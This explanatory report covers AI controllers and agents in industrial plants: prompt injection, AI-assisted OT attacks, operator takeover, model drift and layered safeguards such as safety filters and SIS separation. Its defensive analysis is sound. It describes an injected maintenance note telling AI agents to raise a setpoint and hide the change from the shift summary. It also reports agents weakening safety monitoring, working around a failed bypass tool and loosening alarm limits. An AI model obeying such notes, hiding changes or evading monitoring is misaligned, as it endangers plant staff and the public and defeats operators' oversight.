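Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in material a language model will read, so that the model follows them. CISA lists it among the security risks specific to AI systems. It works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. A developer can tell the model never to obey anything in a maintenance note, but that warning is part of the same text. Training can make the model more likely to follow the developer's instructions, but can't guarantee that it will.

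Conventional control software has much less of this problem. A command to a PLC has a fixed format, with set places for the address and the value, and the software does not treat text in a comment field as a command.

Suppose an intruder uses a contractor's account to file a note about the level gauge on a distillation column. The note describes a routine recalibration but ends with an instruction for AI systems to raise the level setpoint from 50% to 75% and leave the change out of the shift summary. An engineer would find the instruction bizarre and report it, but an AI agent may treat it as part of its task.

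The contractor's account had no permission to change the process. Anyone who can get an agent to read their text can, in effect, use the agent's permissions. In a plant, that text might come from work orders, suppliers' emails, equipment manuals, alarm descriptions or even the names of devices on the network. Few companies protect all of these as carefully as their control commands.

Filters for suspicious instructions help, but an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes 50% at 69 attempts and reaches about 95% at 300. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that catches one wording will probably catch similar ones, but an attacker who sees what fails can improve the next attempt. A plant therefore has to limit what the agent can do after an injection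 succeeds.

### What a misled agent can do

If the agent on the distillation column has read-only access, the injected instruction to raise the setpoint has no effect on the process, but the instruction to leave something out may still work. The agent's summary could omit a high-level alarm, for instance, and the next shift would start with a false understanding of the column's state.

Read access becomes more dangerous when the agent can also send email or open web pages. An attacker could then inject an instruction to copy engineering documents into an outgoing message, and so steal the plant's drawings through an agent that cannot control anything. A plant operator who wants a harmless read-only agent has to restrict where it can send information as well as what it can change.

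An agent that can propose changes might recommend a setpoint of 75% and cite the recalibration as the reason. The setpoint doesn't change until a control-room operator approves the recommendation. The operator is more likely to spot the attack if the screen shows the original note, including its strange last line, beside the agent's explanation.

If the agent has write access to the setpoint, it makes the change itself, and the PID loop fills the base of the column to 75%. The level is then 5 points below its 80% limit instead of 30 points below. If a disturbance then raises the level by half a point a minute, it reaches the limit in 10 minutes instead of an hour.

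A range check can stop this. If the DCS accepts only setpoints between 45% and 55%, it rejects the order for 75%, and the agent can move that setpoint by at most five points. The check fails if the agent can also write to the controller's configuration, because an injected instruction could tell the agent to widen the range first. The agent's account should therefore have no access to the limits, alarms or control logic that restrain it. The DCS has to enforce this restriction, because an attacker can try to override a prompt that forbids such changes.

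The risk also depends on what the agent can read and what it can change. An agent like Rosenthal's, which read a column's state and could set only two purity targets, gives an attacker little text to tamper with and few ways to do harm. These restrictions also limit its usefulness, because much of a language model's appeal is that it can combine measurements with notes, manuals and other documents.

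Many industrial agents still only make recommendations. The IEEE Computer Society describes one that suggests scheduling preventive maintenance by how many cycles a machine has run instead of by the calendar. An operator reviews the evidence and decides. The society expects companies to test agents' recommendations on digital twins, then gradually give the agents more autonomy. Agents could also use these twins to refine possible control logic on their own. The twin needs to be separate from the real controllers so that if an agent reads a malicious note during testing, it can alter only a simulation.

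### Agents that misbehave without an attacker

An agent can misuse its permissions even when nobody has tampered with its inputs. It may invent a plausible reading, which CISA gives as one reason for caution, or carry out an instruction in a way its author never intended. For example, if an engineer asks an agent with access to the alarm settings to reduce nuisance alarms, it could raise the high-level alarm from 70% to 85%, above the level's 80% limit. The engineer would get fewer alarms, but no warning before the column reached the limit.

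OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, though this did not happen in an industrial plant.

Agents may also look for ways around obstacles. Anthropic describes a simulated cyberattack from summer 2025, run with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. When a prepared tool for bypassing a Windows security feature failed, the model, Claude Sonnet 4, found and used another known method. The model was competently carrying out the attack it had been assigned, but an agent that responded the same way during a maintenance task could work around a restriction that its designers meant to be final.

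An agent can give different instructions for the same readings, so rare errors are hard to find in testing. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one out of 1,000 decisions, 100 tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. An agent that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so it would make that mistake about twice a week.

The restrictions that contain an agent hijacked by injected instructions also contain one that errs on its own. The cases differ mainly in timing, since an attacker can wait until the plant is starting up or short of staff, while an accidental error may come at any time. The plant operator may also learn about accidental errors from other customers' experience, if the supplier shares it. CISA says suppliers should tell customers when they find signs that a model can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

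### Attackers who use AI

Attackers can use language models against any plant, including one without its own AI. This adds to the existing threat of cyberattacks with physical impact. Waterfall Security Solutions, a security company, counted 57 such attacks worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. That is a small number, though companies may not report every attack.

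Some attacks require little skill. In 2026, intruders disrupted US water utilities by changing network addresses and setting passwords on controllers they could reach over the internet, which left operators unable to see parts of their process. The Hacker News' *Over 4,400 Rockwell PLCs Exposed Online, 22 Found in Water Attack Cities* (2026) reports that the security company Forescout found 4,407 internet-facing Rockwell controllers on 3 August, 2,844 of them in the United States. Forescout could not confirm that intruders had compromised any of them.

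Laboratory tests suggest that AI can now manage much harder attacks. In October 2026, Booz Allen tested AI agents in an isolated OT laboratory with industrial systems the agents had not seen before. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios, adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment. They reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes, not counting the time needed to breach the perimeter.

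A laboratory test cannot establish a success rate for working plants, whose equipment and monitoring vary widely. But if an agent can find its way through unfamiliar industrial systems this quickly, an operator cannot assume that the plant's own assistant would be harmless if hijacked because it knows nothing about the controllers. Only the assistant's permissions and the layout of the network will limit what it can do.

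The security company Frenos tested planning separately from execution. It gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a specific objective. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that three models produced successful plans in roughly 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 18–32%.

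Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the low scorers lacked the ability or refused to help. The tests also used a fairly simple program to guide the models, and Frenos thinks a better one could have improved their results. However, an attacker would still have to carry out the plan on equipment that may not match the description. Even a failed attempt can disrupt a plant, because industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic.

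Breaking into a controller's own software took more work in a test reported in September 2026. Forescout used an AI model to adapt an existing attack on one PLC from the manufacturer WAGO to work on a different WAGO PLC. The adapted attack worked, but researchers had to guide the AI through dead ends, give it technical context and correct false leads. The last stage alone took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in AI fees. An attempt to take the attack further left the PLC permanently unusable. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, identifies the AI model as Claude and notes that attackers without expert guidance would still face hurdles.

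In Alspach (2026), *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint gives a looser estimate of "$3 and three minutes with an LLM" for studying an unusual target. Forescout's final stage cost about 180 times as much and took about 170 times as long, without counting the researchers' wages, but taking control of a device is harder than reading about it. Even $536 is very little compared with what a company might lose from a day's stoppage.

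In January 2026, an intruder who had broken into the business network of the water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, used Claude to study the network, according to the industrial security company Dragos. According to Alspach, the model helped the intruder identify an industrial gateway and a platform for managing plant equipment, then researched how to get into them. The intruder was working from the business network towards the plant, and many AI projects cross the boundary between the two.

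Restrictions by AI companies offer limited protection. Booz Allen also ranks models on attacks against an ordinary computer network, not a plant. In its October 2026 update, every US frontier provider it tested restricted autonomous attacks, but models that refused to attack would still help find software weaknesses. GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model that people can run on their own computers without a provider monitoring its use, scored 70 for carrying out attacks, compared with 86 for the best US model.

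### Why cheap attacks matter more to a connected plant

Obscurity used to give unusual plants some protection. If only 12 copies of a control system exist, few attackers will spend months learning it to attack one victim. Cheap AI help makes such a target worthwhile even if the attacker can never reuse the work. It also lets attackers use ordinary methods, such as trying weak passwords on exposed equipment, against many more plants.

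More attempts do most harm where there are more ways in. Suppose each attempt on a connection has a probability q of success, and attackers make n attempts a year on each of k connections. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one break-in during the year is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^(kn)

The table shows the results when q is 0.1%. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Connections | 10 attempts a year on each | 100 attempts a year on each |
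|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 39.4% |

When attempts become ten times as frequent, the risk rises by about 8 percentage points for the plant with one connection and about 34 for the plant with five. A plant that added four connections for AI services when attempts were rarer might have judged the extra risk of about 4 points acceptable. At the higher frequency, the same connections add about 30 points. Real connections also share passwords, suppliers and software, so one successful attack may open several at once.

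Defenders benefit from cheap AI too. Wieczorek expects it to make custom protection affordable even for a system with only 12 copies in the world. In PNNL's exercise, AI let staff reconstruct an attack in three hours instead of several weeks, by the laboratory's own estimate. But plants can't always apply a fix immediately, because testing and upgrading a system may interrupt the process.

Closing a connection is often quicker. If a plant opens its supplier's access for two hours a week instead of leaving it on, an intruder can use it only about 1% of the time. A human attacker might give up before the next session, but software can keep watching indefinitely. As Harry Thomas of Frenos told Sabin, "AI doesn't have the problem with patience". Each session therefore also has to limit which systems the supplier can reach.

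## Can control-room operators notice a failing model and take over?

Many safeguards for a learned controller, from the off switch at Yokkaichi to the approval screen for an AI agent, depend on a control-room operator noticing a problem in time. Operators can realistically do this if the process moves slowly and a reliable alarm warns them early. It becomes less realistic the longer a model has worked well, because operators get out of practice and have less reason to doubt it.

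### Five steps and a rising level

To take over, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide to intervene, act, and bring the process back to normal. Everything before the recovery has to fit into the time left before the process reaches a dangerous limit:

t(notice) + t(diagnose) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(available)

Suppose a learned controller on the distillation column starts to close the bottoms valve too far. The level is at 60% and rising by 2 points a minute, so it will reach the alarm at 70% in five minutes and the limit at 80% in ten. An operator who notices the rise after four minutes has six minutes for the other steps before the level reaches the limit, while one who waits for the alarm has five.

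Recovery takes longer. If one percentage point equals 20 litres, a level rising by 2 points a minute is gaining 40 litres a minute. Suppose the operator who noticed after four minutes takes another four to diagnose the problem, decide what to do and open the valve enough to raise the outflow by 60 litres a minute. By then the level has reached 76%. It then falls by one point a minute, so it takes 26 minutes to return to 50%.

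A failing model is hard to notice because one or two people may run a whole plant from the control room. *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response*, by the consultancy Human Reliability, points out that they cannot see every measurement at once. They therefore rely on alarms, but if an intruder has falsified the level reading, the alarm may stay silent while the screen shows a normal level, and the ten minutes can pass without any warning.

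A learned controller also makes diagnosis harder. When a PID loop closes the outlet valve while the level is high, an operator can tell at once that something is wrong. An odd action by a learned controller may be a fault or a good solution that nobody had thought of, and the operator may have only minutes to work out which. At Yokkaichi, operators phoned to ask about stopping the AI because of unfamiliar valve movements that turned out to be harmless.

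Operators may also have personal reasons to decide badly. Venger and Dozortsev (2023), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a "motivational trap" for an operator whose AI system recommends an expensive shutdown. Rejecting good advice or accepting bad advice makes the operator look unskilled, and accepting good advice makes the AI look quicker or smarter. Only rejecting bad advice reflects well on the operator. The operator may also expect to be blamed for an accident.

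Venger and Dozortsev simulated operators who could continue, stop the process or make one more observation. The best strategy depended on how fast the hazard developed and how often the AI raised false alarms or missed real dangers. More checking is useful only if the process leaves time for it.

### Why good automation makes takeover harder

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of this problem, drew mainly on the process industries. Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to people. Operators then have to handle the rare, difficult cases without the routine work that would have prepared them.

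An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so an operator who used to run the column well by hand may make the level oscillate after taking over. They may not be able to tell whether the fault or their own corrections are causing it.

Operators also lose their sense of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the current state of the process. The operator in the example has six minutes, which is enough to switch to manual control and open the valve, but probably not to find out why the model closed it or whether other settings are wrong too.

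Operators cannot solve this problem by watching more carefully. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a source where little happens for only about half an hour. Keeping a log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic alarms therefore have to do the monitoring, which leaves open who will notice when the alarms fail.

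Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking people to check a computer that controls the process better than they can. Operators cannot verify the computer's decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. This was true even of the conventional computers of 1983, which followed written rules that engineers could at least consult afterwards.

"Ironies of Automation" draws on earlier studies and industrial experience, not an experiment. Some of its evidence is anecdotal, such as an account of a plant where managers had to be present at night because operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that isn't possible, having them practise on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training has to cover general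 strategies as well as particular responses.

Operators were already losing manual practice before learned controllers arrived, because PID and MPC had taken over much of the manual work in most plants. Learned controllers can extend this loss to tasks that conventional control never managed, as at Yokkaichi, where one took over work that had given operators regular practice.

### Experiments with AI support

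Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested an AI adviser in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 47 participants. Each person handled three faults in sessions of 15–18 minutes. In one, automatic tank pressure control failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the hardest, a temperature control failure set off a flood of alarms, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator made repairs.

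One group had ordinary support, while the other had an adviser that detected abnormal conditions, showed the relevant procedure and used reinforcement learning to recommend specific control values. The second group reacted and recovered faster, followed the written procedures more accurately and reported a lower workload. The times were rescaled from 0 to 1, so the comparison does not show how many minutes the adviser saved.

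The faster group did not get clearly better results. Both groups recovered the plant about equally often and with similar consequences, and the group without AI scored higher on overall performance. That score is hard to interpret because Abbas and colleagues define it by recovery time in one place and by how correctly participants stabilised the system in another. They also report lower situational awareness (knowledge of what the process is doing) in the AI group, although their abstract says the adviser increased it.

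Participants found it difficult to recover the plant and follow the adviser's recommendations precisely during the alarm flood, so operators may find an adviser hardest to use when they most need it.

Other experiments with the same kind of plant tested ways of presenting instructions. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) divided 92 volunteers into four groups with different combinations of alarms and paper, on-screen or AI-based procedures. The group with prioritised alarms and paper procedures rated its procedures slightly more helpful than the other groups rated theirs. In *Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures*, a study of 46 participants, those using paper had slightly better situational awareness than those using screens. The differences are small, but they don't support the idea that more digital help always improves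 an operator's understanding.

*Managing the unexpected* (2025) used data from a formaldehyde-plant simulator to look for behaviour that predicts whether an operator will respond correctly to an alarm. Supervisors could use this behaviour as a sign to offer help during an emergency, but a model that predicts operators' mistakes would also need checking.

Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's recommendations as optimal, so their experiment provides little evidence on whether people would notice a bad one. The clearest evidence comes from other fields. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built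 trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Wrong suggestions from a supposed AI reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Wrong AI advice also misled people in a simpler task, judging samples of dark and light cells, in one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. People who received wrong advice misjudged 32–35% of the affected samples, compared with 4% for people working without AI. In the second phase, AI users who had not been warned about AI errors misjudged 24% of samples of the same kind, compared with 15% for those who had, so warnings seem to reduce these errors but do not eliminate them.

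These percentages do not carry over directly to control rooms. Operators get more evidence as the process responds, whereas a mammogram does not change. But a plant model might be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, which would give operators even less reason to check it. Automation bias means failing to intervene in closed loop and accepting bad recommendations in advisory mode. The latter could have happened even during the six months of human review at Yokkaichi.

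### How to recognise model drift

Some failures, such as those caused by model drift, take months to develop. One sign of drift is that the model's predictions get worse. Engineers can measure this by comparing predicted and actual levels over n predictions:

average error = (1/n) Σ |actual level − predicted level|

If the model's average prediction error was 0.5 points at installation and is 1.5 points a year later in similar conditions, the model no longer describes the column well. A reinforcement-learning policy may produce only valve positions, with no prediction to check, in which case the plant needs a separate process model for this test.

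Another sign is that the controller works closer to its limits. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until it no longer can. Suppose the bottoms valve normally sits half open, and each month fouling cuts the flow at any given opening by 2% of the original amount. To keep the outflow constant, the controller has to open the valve to 62.5% after ten months and to 100% after 25. The level stays at 50% until the valve can open no further and then starts to rise, so an operator watching only the level would have no earlier warning.

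A third sign of a failing model is that operators override it more often. However, they override it only when they notice an error, so if they come to trust the model too much, overrides may fall while its performance gets worse. Engineers should therefore compare the number of overrides with the prediction errors and valve positions.

An attack can produce all of these signs, as the table shows.

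| Sign | Ordinary cause | Possible attack | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error grows slowly | Fouling, ageing or a changing feed | An intruder gradually shifts a sensor reading | Independent gauge or laboratory sample |
| Prediction error jumps | Maintenance or a replaced sensor | False readings begin | Maintenance log and network records |
| Valve stays near a limit | A fouled valve or higher production | False readings or altered commands | Separate flow measurement and valve inspection |
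| Operators override more often | The model no longer suits the plant | A backdoor trigger or altered model file | Conditions at each override and the file's digital signature |

Engineers who mistake an attack for drift can make the attack worse. They usually respond to drift by retraining the model on recent records, which in an attack would poison the training data with the intruder's false readings. They should therefore check the measurements against an independent source before retraining.

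### Whether explanations help

An explanation might show an operator which measurements most influenced a valve movement. This could expose a model that reacts strongly to an irrelevant temperature. Explanations are much less useful when the input data is false. If the gauge reads 75% when the true level is 50%, the explanation "opening the valve because the level is high" describes the model's behaviour correctly but gives the operator false confidence about the column.

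Evidence from medicine also gives reason for caution. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-ray images before and after seeing an AI decision and a heatmap that marked parts of the image. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right but fell by 4.8 points (9.6 among students) when it was wrong. The AI's mistakes misled people despite the heatmap, although these figures don't separate the heatmap's effect from the decision's.

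With these figures, such a system still improves average accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 26% of the time, since 0.26 × 13.4 roughly equals 0.74 × 4.8. But a plant cannot judge explanations by average accuracy alone, because one missed fault may outweigh the benefit of many correct valve movements.

Explanations also draw attention away from other information. Eye-tracking in Abbas and colleagues' experiment showed that people with the AI adviser concentrated more on its suggestions than on the written procedure. This may be efficient when the advice is right, but it leaves people less attention for evidence that the advice is wrong.

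A forecast the operator can check would probably be more useful than a list of influential measurements. If the screen shows the model's forecast that the level will fall to 52% within ten minutes, and an independent gauge still reads 60% after that time, the operator can see that something is wrong without understanding the neural network. None of these experiments tested such a display for a failing plant controller, and a ten-minute forecast would come too late for the rising level in the example.

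### Who can still run the plant by hand?

Noticing that the model is failing helps little if nobody can run the process without it. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, asked about a more extreme case in its 2026 survey of industrial control security (SANS, 2026). It asked whether critical processes could sustain safe manual production for more than 48 hours without central control from a distributed control system (DCS) or similar system.

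Of the 696 practitioners surveyed, 15% said their sites were fully capable of this, 34% said partially capable and 40% did not know (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren’t so sure*). The "don't know" answers may be the most worrying, because a plant operator cannot plan around an ability that nobody has tested. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that only 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year and 16% have never formally tested them.

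Senior executives were more confident. In a separate, smaller SANS survey, every executive who answered expected production to continue if the company's business network were fully compromised, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. The two groups answered different questions, so the contrast is only suggestive. Zorz adds that just 58% of the executives' emergency exercises required plant managers and front-line staff to take part, although they would have to run the process by hand.

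The survey does not show that AI has eroded manual skills, because it did not compare plants with and without learned controllers. Losing the whole DCS is also much worse than switching off one model. Seven vendors sponsored the survey, and several of them sell monitoring tools for industrial networks. The survey also does not establish that manual skills have declined. In an earlier SANS survey, 56% of organisations had a documented and practised plan for running their control systems in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident, but an organisation can have such a plan without being able to run safely for two days.

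A plant's ability to switch to manual control also depends on particular people. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key individuals would delay their response or put it at severe risk. A plant that introduces a learned controller while its experienced operators are still working may have a good fallback at first and lose it as they retire. Bainbridge raised the same concern in 1983, noting that the people monitoring automated systems were former manual operators and that later generations would not have their skills.

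### Weighing human error against lost practice

Automation also removes opportunities for human error, including mistakes caused by fatigue at the end of a night shift. People were never a perfect safeguard. Amazu and colleagues note that overlapping displays made it harder to identify critical alarms at the Buncefield oil depot in England, and that investigators of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery found outdated procedures, false alarms and operators who had not followed procedures correctly.

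Whether automation reduces serious failures overall depends on how often people still have to take over and how well they do it. Operators who adjust a column like the one at Yokkaichi every 15 minutes would make about 35,000 adjustments a year. If they got one in 1,000 wrong, and one in 100 of those errors caused a serious upset, manual control would cause about 0.35 serious upsets a year.

Now suppose a learned controller makes these adjustments without error but needs a person to take over twice a year. If 10% of takeovers fail, there are 0.2 upsets a year, and automation is safer than manual control. If lack of practice raises the failure rate to 30%, there are 0.6 upsets a year, and manual control is safer. These figures are invented, but they show that a large reduction in routine errors doesn't guarantee fewer upsets overall. Practice matters because automation is safer in this example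 only if fewer than about 18% of takeovers fail.

People also prevent failures in ways that error counts do not measure. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, even though many of their solutions depend on it. An operator who departs from a procedure may be making a mistake or adapting to a situation its writers did not foresee. A learned controller removes both the mistakes and the adaptations from routine work, but the plant still depends on operators to adapt in an emergency.

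There is a strong case for automating frequent, well-understood adjustments, provided that operators keep practising and the process gives them time to act. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown could work when a process can be left for several minutes while the operator finds out what is happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she called for a reliable automatic response, and concluded that nobody should build a process if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

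## Can a plant stay safe when its controller is wrong?

A plant can stay safe with a faulty controller if other equipment limits what the controller can do and shuts the process down when those limits fail. That equipment must not depend on the same measurements, computers or valves as the controller, because one fault could otherwise defeat both.

In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026), a process automation consultant, argues that AI safety mostly tries to make the model trustworthy, while process safety assumes that any operator, controller, program or sensor may eventually be wrong. Koelemij concludes that a learned model may optimise a process but should never also be responsible for protecting it. Engineers have long protected plants this way against badly tuned loops and operators' mistakes.

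As an example, a tank receives 100 litres a minute, and each percentage point of its level equals 20 litres. The outlet valve releases 2 litres a minute for each percentage point it is open, so the level holds steady when the valve is half open. The tank spills at 95%, and its engineers can combine six safeguards to keep the level below 90%.

| Safeguard | On the tank | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
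|---|---|---|---|
| Output limit | Keeps the valve between 40% and 60% open | A command to shut the valve completely | A wrong position within the range |
| Rate limit | Lets the valve move 1 point a minute at most | Sudden jumps and fast swings | A slow move in the wrong direction |
| Safety filter | Reduces requests that would bring the level too close to 90% | Dangerous requests, even within the output limits | Errors in the level reading or the process model |
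| Fallback controller | Gives the valve to a PID loop | Model failures that a monitor detects in time | Undetected failures, or conditions the PID loop cannot handle |
| Alarm | Alerts the control-room operator at 85% | Faults slow enough for a person to correct | Fast faults, or any fault hidden by a false reading |
| SIS | Closes a separate inlet valve at 92% | A rising level, whatever the cause | Failure of its own sensor, logic or valve, and harm that does not raise the level |

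### Limits on position and speed

An output limit is easy to install and test, but it restricts the valve position and does not directly limit the tank level. Suppose the model holds the valve at 40%, the lowest position allowed. The outflow is then 80 litres a minute, so the level rises from 50% to 90% in 40 minutes, even though every command is within the limit.

According to the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, danger in a dynamic system depends on the state of the process, which does not respond instantly to the controller. India has adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

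A narrower valve range slows the damage but weakens the controller. If the valve can move only between 48% and 52%, a wrong position takes at least 200 minutes to raise the level by 40 points. But the outflow can reach only 104 litres a minute, so an inflow of 110 would fill the tank even with a perfect controller. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it merely imitates the limiter, which removes the reason for installing the component.

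The rate limit gains little time in this example. The valve now takes ten minutes to close from 50% to 40%, and the tank reaches 90% after 45 minutes instead of 40. The limit also slows the correction. The valve needs ten minutes to move back to 50%, and a level that was rising by one point a minute rises another five points in that time. Rate limits are more useful against sudden, large commands, which can damage equipment before anyone reacts.

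### How a safety filter works

A safety filter predicts the effect of each request and changes it only if necessary. Let h be the margin, meaning the distance between the level and its 90% limit. At every step k, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise (a − r)²

subject to h(k+1) ≥ (1 − g)·h(k)

Here r is the action the model requests, a is the action the filter allows, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the margin one step may use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this condition as a control barrier function for systems that act at fixed intervals. The filter picks the permitted action nearest to the request, so a safe request passes unchanged.

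Suppose the tank is at 80%, g is 0.2, and the model outputs a rise of 5 points. The margin below the 90% limit is 10 points and must be at least 8 after the step, so the filter cuts the rise to 2 points. If the model keeps outputting a rise of 5, the filter allows 1.6 points at the next step and 1.28 at the one after. After ten steps, the margin is 10 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 1.1 points. The level keeps approaching 90% but never reaches it.

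If the gauge reads 10 points low, the filter receives 70% when the true level is 80%, and calculates a margin of 20 points. It allows a rise of 4 points, then 3.2, then 2.56. The filter solves its optimisation problem correctly at every step, but the true level passes 90% on the fourth step and the tank spills on the seventh, while the reading is still below 86%.

Engineers could allow for this error by setting the filter's limit at 80%, which gives up a tenth of the tank's capacity. That would cover an error of 10 points but not one of 20, and an intruder who falsifies the reading can choose the size of the error.

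The filter's process model can also be wrong. Suppose the gauge is accurate, but an unmeasured inflow adds one percentage point to the level at every step. If the learned controller keeps requesting the largest rise the filter allows, the level passes 90% on the fifth step and gradually approaches 95%. A filter can allow for the worst expected disturbance, but it then intervenes earlier in normal operation.

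Even a filter with good data only limits how quickly the process approaches danger, and does not bring the process back. TR 5469 therefore suggests using such a filter as a detector that hands control to a conventional, stabilising controller.

### When a simpler controller takes over

Research on satellites uses the same idea. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes a switching design, often called Simplex, in which a neural network keeps control as long as the predicted path stays within a safe region. Otherwise, a verified back-up takes over. Engineers only have to verify the back-up and the switch, which are much simpler than the neural network.

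The back-up has to take over while it can still recover the process. *Learning When to Act* (2026) sets the switching threshold below the point at which the back-up would need more force than the actuators can supply. Suppose the tank's inflow rises to 120 litres a minute while the valve is at 40%. The level then rises by 2 points a minute, and the valve has to open to 60% to stop it. The rate limit lets the valve open by only one point a minute, so this takes 20 minutes, and the level gains another 20 points. The back-up would therefore have to take over before the level passed 70%, unless engineers exempted it from the rate limit.

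The plant also needs a way to detect that the model is failing. A monitor can look for inputs unlike the training data, but TR 5469 notes that simple bounds on each input are unlikely to reveal gaps in that data when there are many inputs. A monitor can instead compare the model's output with known boundaries or with a second model. If the monitor itself uses AI, its designers have to justify how independent it is of the model it checks.

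This issue will become more pressing as researchers train safeguards as well as controllers. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a learned filter on the quadruple-tank process, a standard laboratory benchmark, with limits on tank levels and inputs. Such a filter has to be easier to verify than the controller it restrains, or operators will face the same verification problem with the filter.

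### Multiplying the layers

Engineers estimate the combined effect of their safeguards with a layers-of-protection analysis. They start with the rate of demands, meaning events that would cause an accident if no protection worked, and multiply it by the probability that each layer fails:

accident rate = demand rate × P(operator fails) × P(SIS fails)

Suppose the controller loses control of the level once in ten years, the operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and the safety instrumented system (SIS) fails one time in 100. The accident rate is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or one accident in 10,000 years.

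A learned controller can change the demand rate without altering the SIS. If it causes one demand a year, the accident rate rises to one in 1,000 years, and if it causes one a month, to about one in 83 years. A good model could also lower the demand rate by keeping the level steadier than the previous controller did. It is hard to show which of these is true. Ruling out a demand rate above one in ten years with 95% confidence would take about 30 years without a demand, by the calculation applied earlier to the four-year Yokkaichi record.

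Multiplication also assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose a fraction b of the demands comes from a fault that disables the alarm and the SIS as well, such as a stuck level gauge that all three use. The formula becomes

accident rate = demand rate × [b + (1 − b) × 0.1 × 0.01]

| Demands | Accidents if the layers are independent | Accidents if 1% of demands disable both layers |
|---|---|---|
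| One in ten years | One in 10,000 years | One in 910 years |
| One a year | One in 1,000 years | One in 91 years |
| One a month | One in 83 years | One in 7.6 years |

A shared fault that causes just 1% of demands makes accidents about 11 times as frequent. Improving the safety instrumented system (SIS) would barely help, since almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared gauge. A separate level sensor for the SIS would help far more, ideally one of a different type so that the same deposit or calibration mistake does not affect both. The SIS also needs its own shut-off valve, because a second sensor does not help if the valve is stuck.

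The same calculation applies to conventional plants. A learned controller makes the demand rate uncertain and tempts operators to connect more systems to the same data.

### Failures that an attacker arranges

Unlike a random failure, an attack can be timed to happen when the other layers have failed. An intruder who can reach both the controller and the SIS might disable the SIS, hide the alarm and then raise the level. The factors of 0.1 and 0.01 then both become 1. If the chance of such an attack is 1% a year, accidents happen at least once in 100 years on average, however reliable the equipment is against ordinary faults.

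An intruder who controls only the learned model is in a much weaker position. They can create a demand on the SIS at any time, but the alarm and the SIS still work, and the first unexplained shutdown may lead staff to the cause. Separating the SIS from the model is therefore at least as valuable against attackers as against accidents. Koelemij says that AI and optimisation systems should be unable to change shutdown logic or trip settings, suppress safety functions or bypass safeguards. The SIS can send its readings to the DCS for display, but it should not accept commands from the network where the model runs.

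A careful attacker may avoid shutdowns altogether. Koelemij describes a compromised model that gradually moves setpoints, delays maintenance and changes alarm priorities. Each step is plausible by itself, but together they bring the process so close to its limits that an ordinary disturbance can push it past them. This is an expert's scenario, not a documented incident, but it is consistent with the filter calculation, in which a level can stay close to its limit for a long time without breaking any rule.

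### Tests on simulated plants

Rosenthal also ran the distillation column's language-model agent with a runtime check. Before each pair of purity targets took effect, a program copied the simulated column's state, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead and checked it against nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and actuators. If the copy broke a limit, the program blocked the new targets and kept the last pair it had accepted.

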